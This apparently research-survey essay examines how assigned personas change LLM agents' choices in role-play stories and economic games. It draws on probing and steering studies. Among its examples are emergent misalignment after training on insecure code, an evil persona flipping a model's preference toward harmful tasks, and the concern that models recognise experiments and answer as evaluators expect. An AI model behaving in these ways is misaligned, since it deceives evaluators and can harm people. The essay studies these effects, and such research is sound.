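| Wait | 1 | 5 | 5 | 22% |
| Refuse | 3 | 4 | 12 | 52% |
| Threaten | 6 | 1 | 6 | 26% |

The persona calls most strongly for a threat, and the model without the persona would usually wait, so the character most often refuses. If the model by itself would never make a threat, no persona could produce one, although the character might still describe itself in an interview as someone who makes threats.

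The formula organizes the data rather than being a finding, because some set of values for q will always make the product match the data, as long as the default gives every action some chance. It becomes testable only if q is the same for every model. A change of persona would then multiply the odds of cooperating by the same factor in every model, so it couldn't raise cooperation in one and lower it in another. That is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' interrogation game, where Gemini 3.1 cooperated much more when the prompt called it cooperative instead of selfish, and Qwen3 cooperated much less. So q probably has to include how each model interprets the persona and the situation.

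### One refusal in a manor house

To compare choices, the judge sorts every action by how hard the character pushes.

| Label | What the character does |
|---|---|
| Yield | gives way, drops a claim or complies under pressure |
| Hold | waits, watches or keeps to routine |
| Press | pursues a goal by ordinary means, such as asking, negotiating or cooperating |
| Oppose | openly refuses, challenges or accuses, without threatening harm |
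| Cross | uses force, threats, coercion, theft, deception or rule-breaking |

The judge first reads the card and the situation without seeing what the character did. It names the label the card calls for, and sometimes a neighboring label that the card also supports. These form the implied set, I. The judge then labels the action taken, y, and the default, y⁰, without knowing which is which. Two measures follow:

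adherence = the share of decisions where y is in I

efficacy = the share of decisions where y is in I and y⁰ ≠ y

Adherence counts how often a character obeys its persona. Efficacy counts how often it obeys and the version without the persona acts differently.

In one story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, have finished a job in the manor of Lady Isolde Varne and want their pay and the way out. Isolde orders them to wait in separate rooms. Caspar, played by GPT-5.5, refuses to leave Nell. The judge had decided that his persona called for "oppose", because his card puts protecting a companion above his own comfort, and it labeled his refusal "oppose" as well. Without the card, Caspar instead walks toward the foyer as directed while looking for exits, which the judge labeled "press".

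That puts the decision in the lower left cell of the table below. The other three cells show how the same scene could have gone.

| | Caspar's action fits his persona | Caspar's action doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Default has the same label** | Obeyed but not needed: both versions refuse | Overridden: both versions walk to the foyer |
| **Default has a different label** | Obeyed and effective: Caspar refuses, the other version walks | Neither: Caspar walks, the other version stands and waits |

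(The label for the walk is debatable. The judge's checklist counts complying under pressure as yielding, and it asks about yielding before pressing. The decision stays in the same cell either way, but the persona would have moved Caspar three steps up the scale instead of one.)

### Obeying a persona and being changed by it

The next table gives the results for the 2,824 decisions as percentages. The last column covers only decisions where the persona called for crossing a line.

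| Model | Adherence | Default fits the persona | Efficacy | Calls to cross a line followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 74 | 17 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83 | 73 | 16 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83 | 81 | 7 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86 | 74 | 18 | 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80 | 72 | 16 | 79 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84 | 74 | 16 | 87 |

At about three decisions in four, the model's default choice already fitted the persona, so most of its adherence required no change in what it did. An evaluator who saw only the adherence figures would therefore overestimate the personas' influence.

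*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in advice from two characters on the same model, one skeptical and the other warm and earnest. Their main recommendations converged, though the skeptic added strategic contingencies that fit its description. The paper attributes the shared recommendations to the model. However, two people with such different temperaments might also agree because the advice was sound.

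How often the default fits depends on which characters the experimenter picks. In these stories, 53% of the calls were for "press", the label for asking, negotiating and cooperating, which is how an assistant behaves most of the time. Fanatical characters would have matched the default less often. The labels are also broad, so if a persona turned a polite request into hard bargaining, the label would still be "press".

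A study of whole populations has a comparable weakness, because its percentages are not fixed properties of personas either. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) measured how much of the variation in comments per post the persona and the model each explained. With two models in the population, the persona explained 9% and the model 10%. With four, the persona explained 6% and the model 32%, but gpt-oss alone accounted for most of the increase in the model's share.

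Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona changes fewer than one in five choices. Their appendix supports a weaker claim, because it treats efficacy as a lower bound on the share of choices the persona changed and adherence as an upper bound. For GPT-5.5, those bounds are 17% and 86%.

### Calls to cross a line

When a persona called for crossing a line, the characters did so 80% of the time across all six models, and the defaults did so 66% of the time. The paper interprets the shortfall as a limit set by the model on how far a character will go, while the persona determines who the character is. Across all decisions, the default was weaker than what the persona called for in about one in six and stronger in about one in ten. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) offers some independent support, finding that models portray villains less faithfully than kind characters and do worst with deceit,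 manipulation and selfishness.

The scale could produce much of this pattern, however. "Cross" is the strongest label, so every miss there has to be downward. Characters whose persona called for yielding did so only 67% of the time, and every miss was upward. Those told in effect to hold did so 69% of the time, and almost all their misses were upward. The models therefore missed calls for restraint more often than calls to cross a line, which looks more like a pull toward the middle than an upper limit. Calls stronger than "press" also outnumbered weaker ones by about three to one, so a model that drifted toward "press" would seem cautious on average. GPT-5.5's 64% is better evidence of a limit, since the other five models faced the same top label and scored 79% or more.

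The endings of the replays also suggest that the models are cautious. Only 7 of 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and about half came to a standstill, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. The personas didn't cause this, because when GPT-5.5 replayed all 40 stories without personas from the start, 27 came to a standstill, compared with 24 with personas. But other features of the setup may also have contributed. Every character's prompt allowed hesitation, waiting and de-escalation and prohibited adding drama for its own sake, and the same model ran the world in every replay. The comparison with the original stories is also imperfect, since authors usually give their stories an ending, which people improvising the same scenes might not reach.

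### Knowing the character

Isolde's card places her supremacy above any moral restraint. In Claude Sonnet 5's replay, she affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 on traits each time. She then backed down once when the card called for force, as did the version without the card. Across 546 character runs, the correlation between trait score and efficacy ranged from −0.22 to +0.09, depending on the model.

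The near-zero correlation is weak evidence that trait scores and efficacy are unrelated. The average trait scores were all between 93 and 96, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything, and most characters made too few decisions for a precise efficacy figure. A character can also describe its persona perfectly and have zero efficacy because the model would have acted the same way without it. Adherence is a fairer comparison, but it has no consistent link with passing the interviews either. GPT-5.5's characters obeyed more often if they had passed (86% against 77%), but Gemini's obeyed less often (83% against 87%).

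Other experiments have found the same gap between describing a character and acting as one. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 models personas meant to make them agreeable. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire changed a great deal, but their tendency to give in to a user's opinion on moral dilemmas changed little and inconsistently. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), simulated users kept to their food preferences in 81% of survey questions and 49% of chats. Values and attitudes to risk, which matter more for cooperation, held up better, at 71% or more in every setting. The gap isn't universal. When Sakai and colleagues put agreeableness scores in their prompts, models played the prisoner's dilemma differently. Evaluators can use an interview to confirm that a persona is in place, but they still have to measure the model's choices.

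### What the model can still infer

C(m, 0), the rate with no persona, isn't the default in this experiment, because a model without the card can still work out much of what was on it. GPT-5.5 replayed the stories without personas, and the software interviewed its characters and scored them against the cards they had never had. These characters averaged 79 on traits, compared with 96 for characters with cards, and half of them scored about 90 or higher. Names, memories and events were evidently enough to suggest much of the personality.

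The reruns of single decisions gave the model even more information about the character, because it had written the history while it had the card. If Caspar has spent twelve rounds protecting Nell, a model continuing the scene hardly needs a card to have him protect her in the thirteenth. Some of the memories also include motives. Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter in a town short of water, has a memory on her card of wanting "more than anything" to understand a woman whose touch brings water. If she keeps that memory, she still has her reason to act. This may be why the defaults crossed a line so readily when the persona called for it.

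An accident with a personal assistant shows how much a history can do. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent named Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A software fault removed Paul's persona from the system prompt after the first turn but left the conversation intact. He reproduced the fault and found that after a conversation with a person that was full of Paul's persona, none of 20 sessions treated Paul as someone else. After a single automated status check instead, 8 of 10 did. Outward continuity could also mislead. In another test, ten agents without the persona behaved normally, yet every one called itself Claude when asked who it was. (If the assistant is itself a character, these agents had gone from one character to another.)

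If the default still follows the old character, the persona looks less effective than it was. Zhang and colleagues therefore call efficacy a lower bound. Their replays without any personas avoid this problem, but these exist only for GPT-5.5. They also soon diverge from the originals, so the two can't be compared decision by decision.

### One draw of each choice

Chance, by contrast, can make a persona look more effective than it is. The models ran at a setting that makes their choices partly random, and the experiment drew each default only once. Suppose a persona had no effect, and a model chose the called-for label 84% of the time with or without it. Two independent draws would still put 0.84 × 0.16, or about 13% of decisions, in the "obeyed and effective" cell. Some real decisions are more settled than others, which lowers that figure, but Gemini's 7% could easily be chance. The paper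 argues that sorting actions into labels absorbs this noise. Labels do absorb changes in wording, but they don't absorb the randomness when a character might refuse on one draw and negotiate on the next.

Random switches should improve the fit with the persona about as often as they worsen it, so comparing adherence with the share of defaults that fit removes most of their effect. By this measure, the personas raised the fit by 8 to 12 percentage points in five models and by 2 in Gemini.

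Even these figures may be too high because of how the judge chose the decisions. It looked for consequential choices in the finished replays and skipped waiting and routine actions. It was more likely to choose a moment when Caspar happened to refuse than one when he stood still, so a second draw would tend to be milder even with the card in place. This could explain some of the defaults' apparent caution. The effect can't be large for every model, because Gemini's decisions were selected the same way and its defaults were hardly milder than its characters' actions.

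Zhang and colleagues report no reruns with the persona left in, which would serve as a control. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, calls this a null intervention. The software redraws the same decision many times with nothing changed and reports how often the outcome differs. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) recommends always reporting such a baseline, which requires one extra batch of runs. *Thought Branches* (2025) likewise argues that researchers can't interpret a model's reasoning from a single sample.

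To check the judge, three of the paper's authors independently labeled 300 decisions. The judge agreed with their majority at least as well as they agreed with one another. For the actions taken, the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.71 and the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a lenient test, because a majority is steadier than any one annotator and so easier to match. The low agreement among the annotators also shows that the labels leave room for opinion. On these decisions, efficacy was 18% by the human labels and 25% by the judge's. Neither figure is comparable with the table, because the sample deliberately included many disagreements between persona and default. The judge's labels may therefore overstate how often a persona changes a choice, while the reused history causes an understatement, and the published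 data don't show which error is larger.

### Measuring cooperation instead of force

None of these labels means cooperation or defection, because the judge is told to label the manner of an action, not its purpose. Caspar's refusal ranks among the stronger actions on the scale, but it is also an act of loyalty to Nell. On GovSim's lake, a fisherman who politely asks for a bigger catch would "press", while one who publicly challenges an overfisher would "oppose". The judge did record whether each action worked with or against another character, but the paper doesn't report the results. Publishing them would help a little, though characters can also work together against the group's interest, as when two fishermen agree to empty the lake.

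A version with social dilemmas would need an outcome that the rules define. In GovSim, an experimenter could freeze a run in a month when the lake holds 80 tons of fish. The five fishermen can take 40 tons in total, or 8 each, without shrinking the stock, so the software can count a catch of up to 8 tons as cooperation without a judge. The experimenter would then redraw the catch of one fisherman, John, for that month many times with his persona and many times without it. If the cooperation rates are near 50%, 50 draws of each kind estimate the difference between them to within about 20 percentage points, and 200 draws of each kind to within about 10.

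The experimenter would also have to vary the history. The table shows invented cooperation rates for one model with a greedy persona.

| | History written with the persona | History written without it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona in the prompt now | 40% | 55% |
| No persona in the prompt now | 50% | 80% |

A rerun like the one in *ANIMASK* compares only the two rates in the first column, where the persona lowers cooperation by 10 points. The full effect of having the persona throughout, rather than never, is 40 points. For a fair comparison, the lake has to hold the same amount of fish in both histories, or the experimenter has to average over many histories. Otherwise John may take less because there is less to take.

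Finally, the experiment needs an estimate, in tons, of how much the character would take. People who read the persona card could provide it, or the model could predict it as an outside observer. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) similarly tests whether a model can predict how much it will send when playing a given persona in the trust game, where one player sends money, which is tripled, and the other decides how much to return. The set of personas should include some that imply taking much more than the model's default and some that imply taking much less. If a persona implies roughly the default catch, a matching result can show that the model acts consistently with the persona, but not whether the persona had any effect.

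## Whether playing a character changes what the model represents as true

If a persona changes only what a model writes, the model may keep a tendency of its own while playing a greedy John, and it makes sense to look for that tendency. But if the persona also changes the internal states that produce the choice, there may be no separate tendency to find, and "the model's own disposition" can only mean how the model behaves under some other prompt. Catch figures can't distinguish these possibilities, because John takes 20 tons in either case. Researchers have therefore turned to the model's activations, which Lu and colleagues used to locate the assistant. The most direct test so far concerns factual beliefs, which are easier to check than motives.

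### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier. Researchers give a model statements that they know to be true or false, record the activations a at the end of each statement, and choose weights w and a constant b so that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information that separates truth from falsehood. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it answers. The probe may also pick up something that usually goes along with truth, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in print. That is a particular worry with outdated beliefs, which many people once wrote down as fact.

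Sturgeon and colleagues trained such a probe on 1,600 plain statements and used it to study 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and five of them typical people of a period. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Both sets are false, so truth alone can't explain a difference between their scores.

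They induced the characters in four ways. The first two were a detailed system prompt and a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the character. The third was fine-tuning, or further training, on 300 answers in character. The most intensive method, Open Character Training, trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's reflections about himself. For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, a broad malice that appeared after training on insecure code, though most of the models they tested had been trained on harmful medical advice instead.

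### Darwin without the aether

The prompt worked on the model's behavior: when asked for its name, birthplace and occupation, the model always answered in character. The next table shows what happened to false beliefs in Llama after each kind of training. The shift is on a scale where the model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1. In the challenge test, the experimenters made the model assert a false claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the last test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

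| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The 0.12 is uncertain, because the paper gives it once as this shift and once as the difference between believed and rejected falsehoods at one layer of the model. At a deeper layer, that difference is 0.20.)

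After the light fine-tuning, the model often withdrew the claim without dropping the character. For example, it could keep talking as Darwin while no longer claiming that the aether exists. Characters induced by prompts or examples defended their beliefs even less often. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that these three methods change what a model says but hardly change what it represents as true, whereas Open Character Training begins to change both.

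The comparison with emergent misalignment is weaker than it looks in the table because the false claims were different. The misaligned models were tested on harmful falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, and the 0.28 covers only the categories that changed most.

Prompting also had some internal effect. For all 15 characters, the prompt led the probe to score falsehoods the character would have believed higher, relative to their starting points, than falsehoods he would have rejected. The scores stayed close to those of other false statements, so Sturgeon and colleagues consider the effect small, but a persona that altered only the output would not have produced it. After the light fine-tuning, the model also defended higher-scoring claims more often, from about 7% of claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% of those one standard deviation above.

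### From beliefs to motives

None of this applies directly to cooperation. A greedy John and a careful John can want different things while agreeing on every fact about the lake, including that it holds 80 tons and that the group can take 40 without shrinking the stock. A truth probe could therefore show no change even if the persona reversed the agent's aims. It would show only that the greedy agent has the facts it needs to see that it is ruining the lake.

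The closest evidence on wants comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), whose *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports the experiment behind Beckmann and Butlin's phishing example. They had two open models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, estimated how strongly each model favored each task, and trained a probe to predict this from the model's activations. They then showed Gemma 3 27B 500 harmful tasks, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic. When the model was the default assistant, the probe scored the harmless tasks 4.52 higher on average. Under a prompt for an evil persona, it scored the harmful ones 1.15 higher. The scores didn't reverse for a classifier that used another model's encoding of the same conversations, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the change.

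Here a prompt alone reversed the internal reading, while the historical prompts left the truth scores mostly unchanged. The two experiments used different models and probes, but together they suggest that a prompted character's wants can change a model's activations more than the character's beliefs do. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a preference shared by all the personas and found no clear sign of one, which counts against the idea that the model keeps a hidden cooperative preference while playing greedy John.

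This evidence isn't decisive, though. The reversed difference was only a quarter the size of the original, which might mean that some of the assistant's preferences remained. Or the probe, trained on the assistant, may have measured the evil persona's preferences poorly, since its predictions correlated with them at only 0.24. The same probe also separated true statements from false ones, so a "preference" probe and a "truth" probe may partly measure the same thing. And choosing which task to do doesn't require the model to give anything up, whereas cooperating in a social dilemma does.

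### Steering a persona's traits

Money games come closer to cooperation. In these, researchers have tried to turn parts of a persona into directions that they can add to the activations. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, continued the dictator-game research described earlier with a simpler version on Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent had a gender and an age between 20 and 60 and could give a stranger up to $20. To steer the effect of gender, Ma proceeded as follows at each layer, or processing stage, of the model:

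1. Average the activations over the games with female agents and subtract the average for male agents. The result, g, is the gender direction.
2. Remove what g shares with the directions for the other variables. For age, with direction a, this gives u = g − (g · a / |a|²) a.
3. Find the giving direction, d, by subtracting the activations for agents that gave nothing from those for agents that gave $10.
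4. Keep only the part of u that lies along d, which is p = (u · d / |d|²) d.
5. Add αp to the activations while the model decides, where α sets the strength and sign of the push.

Ma pushed the model toward or away from "female" at 61 strengths in each of 31 layers, ran 1,000 games for each of the 1,891 combinations, and estimated how much more likely female agents were than male ones to transfer any money. The difference was statistically significant in 320 combinations. In 315 of those, female agents were more likely to transfer money, even when the push was away from "female". The strength of the push had almost no correlation with the result, which Ma attributes to complex interactions inside the model.

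A simpler explanation is that the steering did not change the gap between male and female agents that Ma measured. The steering adds the same p to both, and p points along the giving direction. It should therefore make all the agents more generous or all of them less so, which needn't change the gap. Before any steering, female agents were slightly more likely to give, by 0.21 in log-odds, too little to distinguish from chance in a single batch of games. If every combination had measured a constant gap of about 0.18, roughly 17% of the estimates would have been significant, nearly all of them positive, which matches what Ma found. The method shows how to build a direction for a persona trait, but the average amount given would have been a better test of whether this direction has any effect.

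Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *ANIMASK*, had clearer results with the same model in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They changed a single word of the persona to make agents generous or selfish. Generous agents gave away 49% of their money on average, selfish ones 22%, and agents with no persona 46%. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find the features that differed most between generous and selfish agents. When they replaced generous agents' values for 328 of these features with those of selfish agents, giving fell by about 10 percentage points. The same swap with randomly chosen features from the remaining candidates lowered giving by less than one point.

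So the word "selfish" changes internal features that help determine the amount, as well as how the agent talks. Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a single direction and applied it to agents with no persona in other games. In the trust game, agents invested an average of 16% of their money without steering, 43% when steered toward generosity and 3% when steered toward selfishness. Contributions in a public-goods game, a social dilemma, shifted in the same directions.

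The researchers built this direction from persona prompts, so it may represent playing a generous person, and adding it may just be another way of assigning that persona. It shows that the model can represent generosity in a form that affects several games, but not how generous the model is without an assigned persona.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) derived a similar direction for Qwen 2.5 7B from answers to moral dilemmas. Pushing the model along it raised the average gift in a $100 dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. Pushing the other way had weaker effects, and a strong push raised the gifts again, so selfishness may not be the reverse of altruism inside the model. They also found that the direction for the model's own altruism partly differed from the one for the altruism it expects of others. A fisherman's restraint depends on both, since holding back makes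 little sense if he expects everyone else to overfish.

Steering can also be more effective than a persona prompt. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) found that steering often beat basic persona prompts in four tasks, including an ultimatum game, though prompts with worked examples narrowed the gap. In a paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) report that steering reliably made models keep more for themselves in allocation games, while personas had a more limited effect. But greater control doesn't mean the researchers have found the model's motive, because more than one direction may account for the same change in output, as the title of *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests.

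### Words and conduct

Steering can even move a model's words and its choices in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang built a steering direction for forgiveness and tested it in a trust game with a partner who had previously betrayed the agent. As they steered more strongly, another model rated the agent's answers as more forgiving, but the agent sent less money. The steered agent talked about rebuilding confidence with small, careful steps and sent about $30 of its $100. Without steering, it tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and focus on what it might gain by investing.

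Ordinary role-play has a similar problem. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* asked three open models how much people with various traits would send in a trust game, and then had the models play 50 such people. For each trait, the researchers ranked the trait's levels by amount sent and compared the predicted ranking with the one from the games. The median correlation across nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation for education was negative in all three models. These figures are rough, because some traits had only two or three levels. Still, an agent's behavior in character evidently doesn't follow reliably from the model's own predictions about that character. Explaining the rules before asking for the prediction didn't help.

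Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, privately surveyed each agent about its opinion on a topic and its openness to persuasion, and called the answers a latent profile. They then paired the agents for conversations and had another model rate how far each pair agreed, from 1 to 5. For Gemma 3 12B, the broad pattern was sensible, with average agreement falling from 3.76 for pairs with the same opinion to 1.90 for pairs with opposite opinions. The details were less sensible. Two agents who both liked something scored 4.8, while two who both disliked it scored 2.6, and telling agents to hold a firm stance made opposed pairs agree slightly more. At least eight of the nine models failed each of the four more demanding tests.

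The low score for shared dislikes could be partly due to judging errors, if the judge sometimes rated agreement with the topic rather than between the speakers. The extra agreement between firm opponents is harder to explain that way and looks more like an assistant's habit of accommodating whoever it is talking to. In GovSim, that habit could produce friendly conversations in the restaurant regardless of what the agents then did on the lake.

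In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) tested whether building the personality in through training would fix this. They fine-tuned two small models on forum posts and dialogues labeled with Myers–Briggs types, then asked tuned and untuned versions to play various types in three situations, such as a dispute over a mask in a supermarket. Three other models tried to identify each speaker's type from the dialogue. The tuned models were no more convincing than the untuned ones, but the three judges agreed with one another so little that this result is tentative. Forum posts may also teach a model little about how the poster's personality type behaves. The experiment scored only dialogue, so even a clear success wouldn't have shown that the agents would act differently with money or fish at stake.

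### What an interview can't reveal

Interviewing an agent has the same limitation. When it answers in character, its answers mostly show that the model has absorbed the persona. The characters in *ANIMASK*, for example, described themselves perfectly but acted otherwise. If the agent is asked to step out of character, the default assistant answers instead, and Sakai and colleagues' questionnaires suggest that its description of itself may predict its choices no better. An evaluator could still use interviews for a particular model and kind of situation, but only after measuring the model's choices there and showing that its answers predict them.

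Researchers lack an internal measure of cooperative motive that doesn't depend on persona prompts. To build one, they could train a probe on agents with no persona in many social dilemmas, using the agents' real choices to accept or avoid a loss. The probe would have to predict choices in dilemmas outside its training data, and distinguish an agent's willingness to hold back from its understanding of the rules and its expectations of others. The timing of the reading also matters, because just before an agent writes "8 tons", its activations probably encode the number 8. A probe could then predict the choice from that number rather than from anything like a motive.

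The researchers could then give the agents a greedy persona. If the reading fell as the catches rose, the persona would have changed whatever the probe measures, as the evil persona did with preferences. If the catches rose while the reading stayed high, whatever the probe measures would have survived the persona but would no longer control the catch. To show that it still affected behavior, the researchers could have another fisherman object to John's catch. Agents with a high reading should cut back more readily than equally greedy agents with a low one, much as the model playing Darwin gave up the aether when someone questioned it.

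## How evaluators remove, replace and vary personas

Without an internal measure of cooperative motive, an evaluator has to change the agent's description and check whether its choices change too. This works only if nothing else changes, which is hard to arrange. A sentence like "You are John, a fisherman" makes the agent human, gives him a trade, hints at what he wants and primes the model for a story about a lake. Evaluators can separate these effects in several ways, but most introduce a new confounding factor.

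### Neutral labels

The smallest replacement for a persona is a generic label, such as "Player 1". In their study of altruism features, Zhang and colleagues used the prompt "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." Two other versions added only the word "generous" or "selfish", which isolates that word's effect about as well as a prompt can. The design can't show the effect of the label "decision maker", because all three versions contained it.

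A staff paper from the US Federal Reserve suggests that such labels can matter a great deal. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave open models a version of the dictator game in which the giver keeps the whole pot if the recipient rejects the offer. A giver who cares only about money should therefore offer nothing. One version of the prompt addressed the model as a participant, another described Player A and Player B and asked the model to take the role of Player A, and a third asked it to advise Player A. The table shows average offers as a percentage of the pot, calculated from the paper's regressions for runs that didn't ask for a rationale.

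| Model | Addressed as "you" | In the role of Player A | Adviser to Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16 | 44 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29 | 51 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46 | 45 | 1 |
| Phi 4 | 54 | 45 | 52 |
| OLMo 2 | 51 | 54 | 53 |

Giving the model the role of Player A, rather than addressing it directly, raised Mistral Small 3.1's offer by 28 points and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's by 18. The label may not be the only cause, because in a first-person prompt printed in the paper the pot is "divided between us", which makes the recipient the user, whom an assistant has been trained to please. A cleaner test would keep the rules identical and add only the words "You are Player A".

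The adviser's column matters for deployment because a company's agent usually handles someone else's money or water. Mistral Small 3.1 gave away almost half the pot as Player A but recommended giving almost nothing when it advised Player A. A study that casts agents as players could greatly overstate how generous such a model would be when representing a client.

### Deleting traits, and sometimes the goal

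Another method keeps the role and deletes the description of character. It isolates the traits but leaves whatever the role label contributes, since

C(m, full persona) − C(m, 0) = [C(m, full persona) − C(m, label)] + [C(m, label) − C(m, 0)].

Suppose a model cooperates 80% of the time with no persona, 60% as "a factory owner" and 50% as a factory owner with a page of ruthless traits. Deleting only the traits raises cooperation by 10 points, while deleting the whole persona raises it by 30. An evaluator who treats the version with only the label as the default would miss two thirds of the persona's effect.

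Deleting the whole persona creates a different problem if the same passage contains the agent's goal. GovSim's description of John includes his wish for a good long-run income. Without it, an agent has rules for catching fish but no stated reason to catch any. If it then catches very little, the lake survives, but this may be because the agent had no goal. The opposite mistake is to replace the deleted goal with a stronger one, as in the climate games, where the prompt without personas included an instruction for agents to find their best response.

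A prompt without a persona can therefore still push a model strongly toward one behavior. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own total points in four social dilemmas. When each game lasted one round, five of the models almost always defected. The sixth and oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma they used, defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so a model that follows the instruction should defect. The instruction suits the study, which tested which arrangements, such as contracts and mediators, make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. But the results don't show how often the models cooperate by default, because the prompt gave them a selfish goal.

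Evaluators can separate the effect of a persona from that of a goal by putting the goal in its own sentence and varying it separately. For example, a model might cooperate 40% of the time with both a trader persona and an instruction to maximize income, 60% with the instruction alone and 90% with neither. Deleting both raises cooperation by 50 points, but deleting only the persona raises it by 20, so the other 30 points come from the goal.

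### Telling the agent that it is an AI

An evaluator can tell the model that it is an AI agent. If the cooperation rate stays the same as with no persona, the model was probably treating itself as an AI already. If the rate changes, either the model had been assuming a different identity or the words "AI agent" suggest a particular character.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to divide $10 with another participant under eight system prompts. One prompt was empty, three were very short, similar to "You are an assistant.", and four came from real products (DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini). The choice among the short prompts made little difference, except for Mixtral. At least in this game, evaluators therefore have less reason to worry about choosing between an empty prompt and a plain assistant prompt.

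The product prompts had larger effects. DeepSeek's made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Claude's changed little. All four were written for AI assistants, so being an AI assistant isn't a single condition. The longer prompts also contain much besides an identity, and the experiment can't show which part made the models generous. (Most answers were close to an even split under every prompt, whereas people give away about 28% on average.)

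An AI identity can also change what the payoffs mean. John has an obvious use for a thousand dollars a ton, but if the agent is an AI, the prompt has to specify whose money it is. An agent that fishes for a client may behave more like Cook and colleagues' advisers than their players.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, varied the AI identity of the partner, not the player. Two models played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, each model received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly. One version of the prompt described the partner as "one other AI agent". The other gave the model's own name as the partner's, so GPT-4o was told it would play GPT-4o. It actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

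(The player's identity may have varied a little by accident. "One other AI agent" implies that the player is an AI too, and the version with a name drops this hint.)

Some prompts also told the models to put collective welfare first or to maximize their own payoff. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when the prompt named that model as its opponent. A second study repeated the first with reworded prompts. It no longer restated the rules and the opponent's identity every round or asked for the model's reasoning.

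| Model | Both collective, study 1 | Both collective, study 2 | Both selfish, study 1 | Both selfish, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first study, models told they were playing a copy of themselves became less cooperative if they had collective instructions and more cooperative if they had selfish ones. When both players were given only the rules, the partner's stated identity changed contributions by about half a point or less. It thus seems to have mattered mainly in combination with the attitude the prompt assigned.

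In the second study, the effect seems to have weakened by more than the slight amount Long and Teplica describe. Across all 36 combinations of model and instructions, the average size of the difference fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and its direction reversed in 14 of them. Three things changed together, so nobody can tell which caused the drop, but the reminders are a plausible cause. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 complained of "the SEVENTH reminder" about the rules and its opponent, and took the repetition as a sign of competition. In another comment, it inferred from the name "Claude Sonnet 4" that it was facing another AI, but gave no sign of recognizing the name as its own.

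In a third study, four real copies of the same model played each game. Under collective instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 now contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it read its own name. So even the partner's identity has no fixed effect. To measure the effect of the player's own identity, an experimenter would have to describe the player as a human, as an AI or not at all, and test each version with each of the same three descriptions of the partner.

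### When the model knows the experiment

A prompt without names, places or traits consists mostly of rules and payoffs, which is how textbooks present these games. A model that recognizes the game may give the textbook's answer or the answer it predicts an experimenter wants.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) estimates how easily models could do this. Its authors audited 576 simulation studies against six requirements, one of which is that agents shouldn't know what the experiment tests. They gave six recent models the instructions from the studies and asked them to infer each study's purpose. The models were right in 65% of cases overall, in 91% for studies of public goods and shared resources, and in 95% for bargaining and dictator games. The figure was only 25% for open-ended agent societies, but that category had just ten studies.

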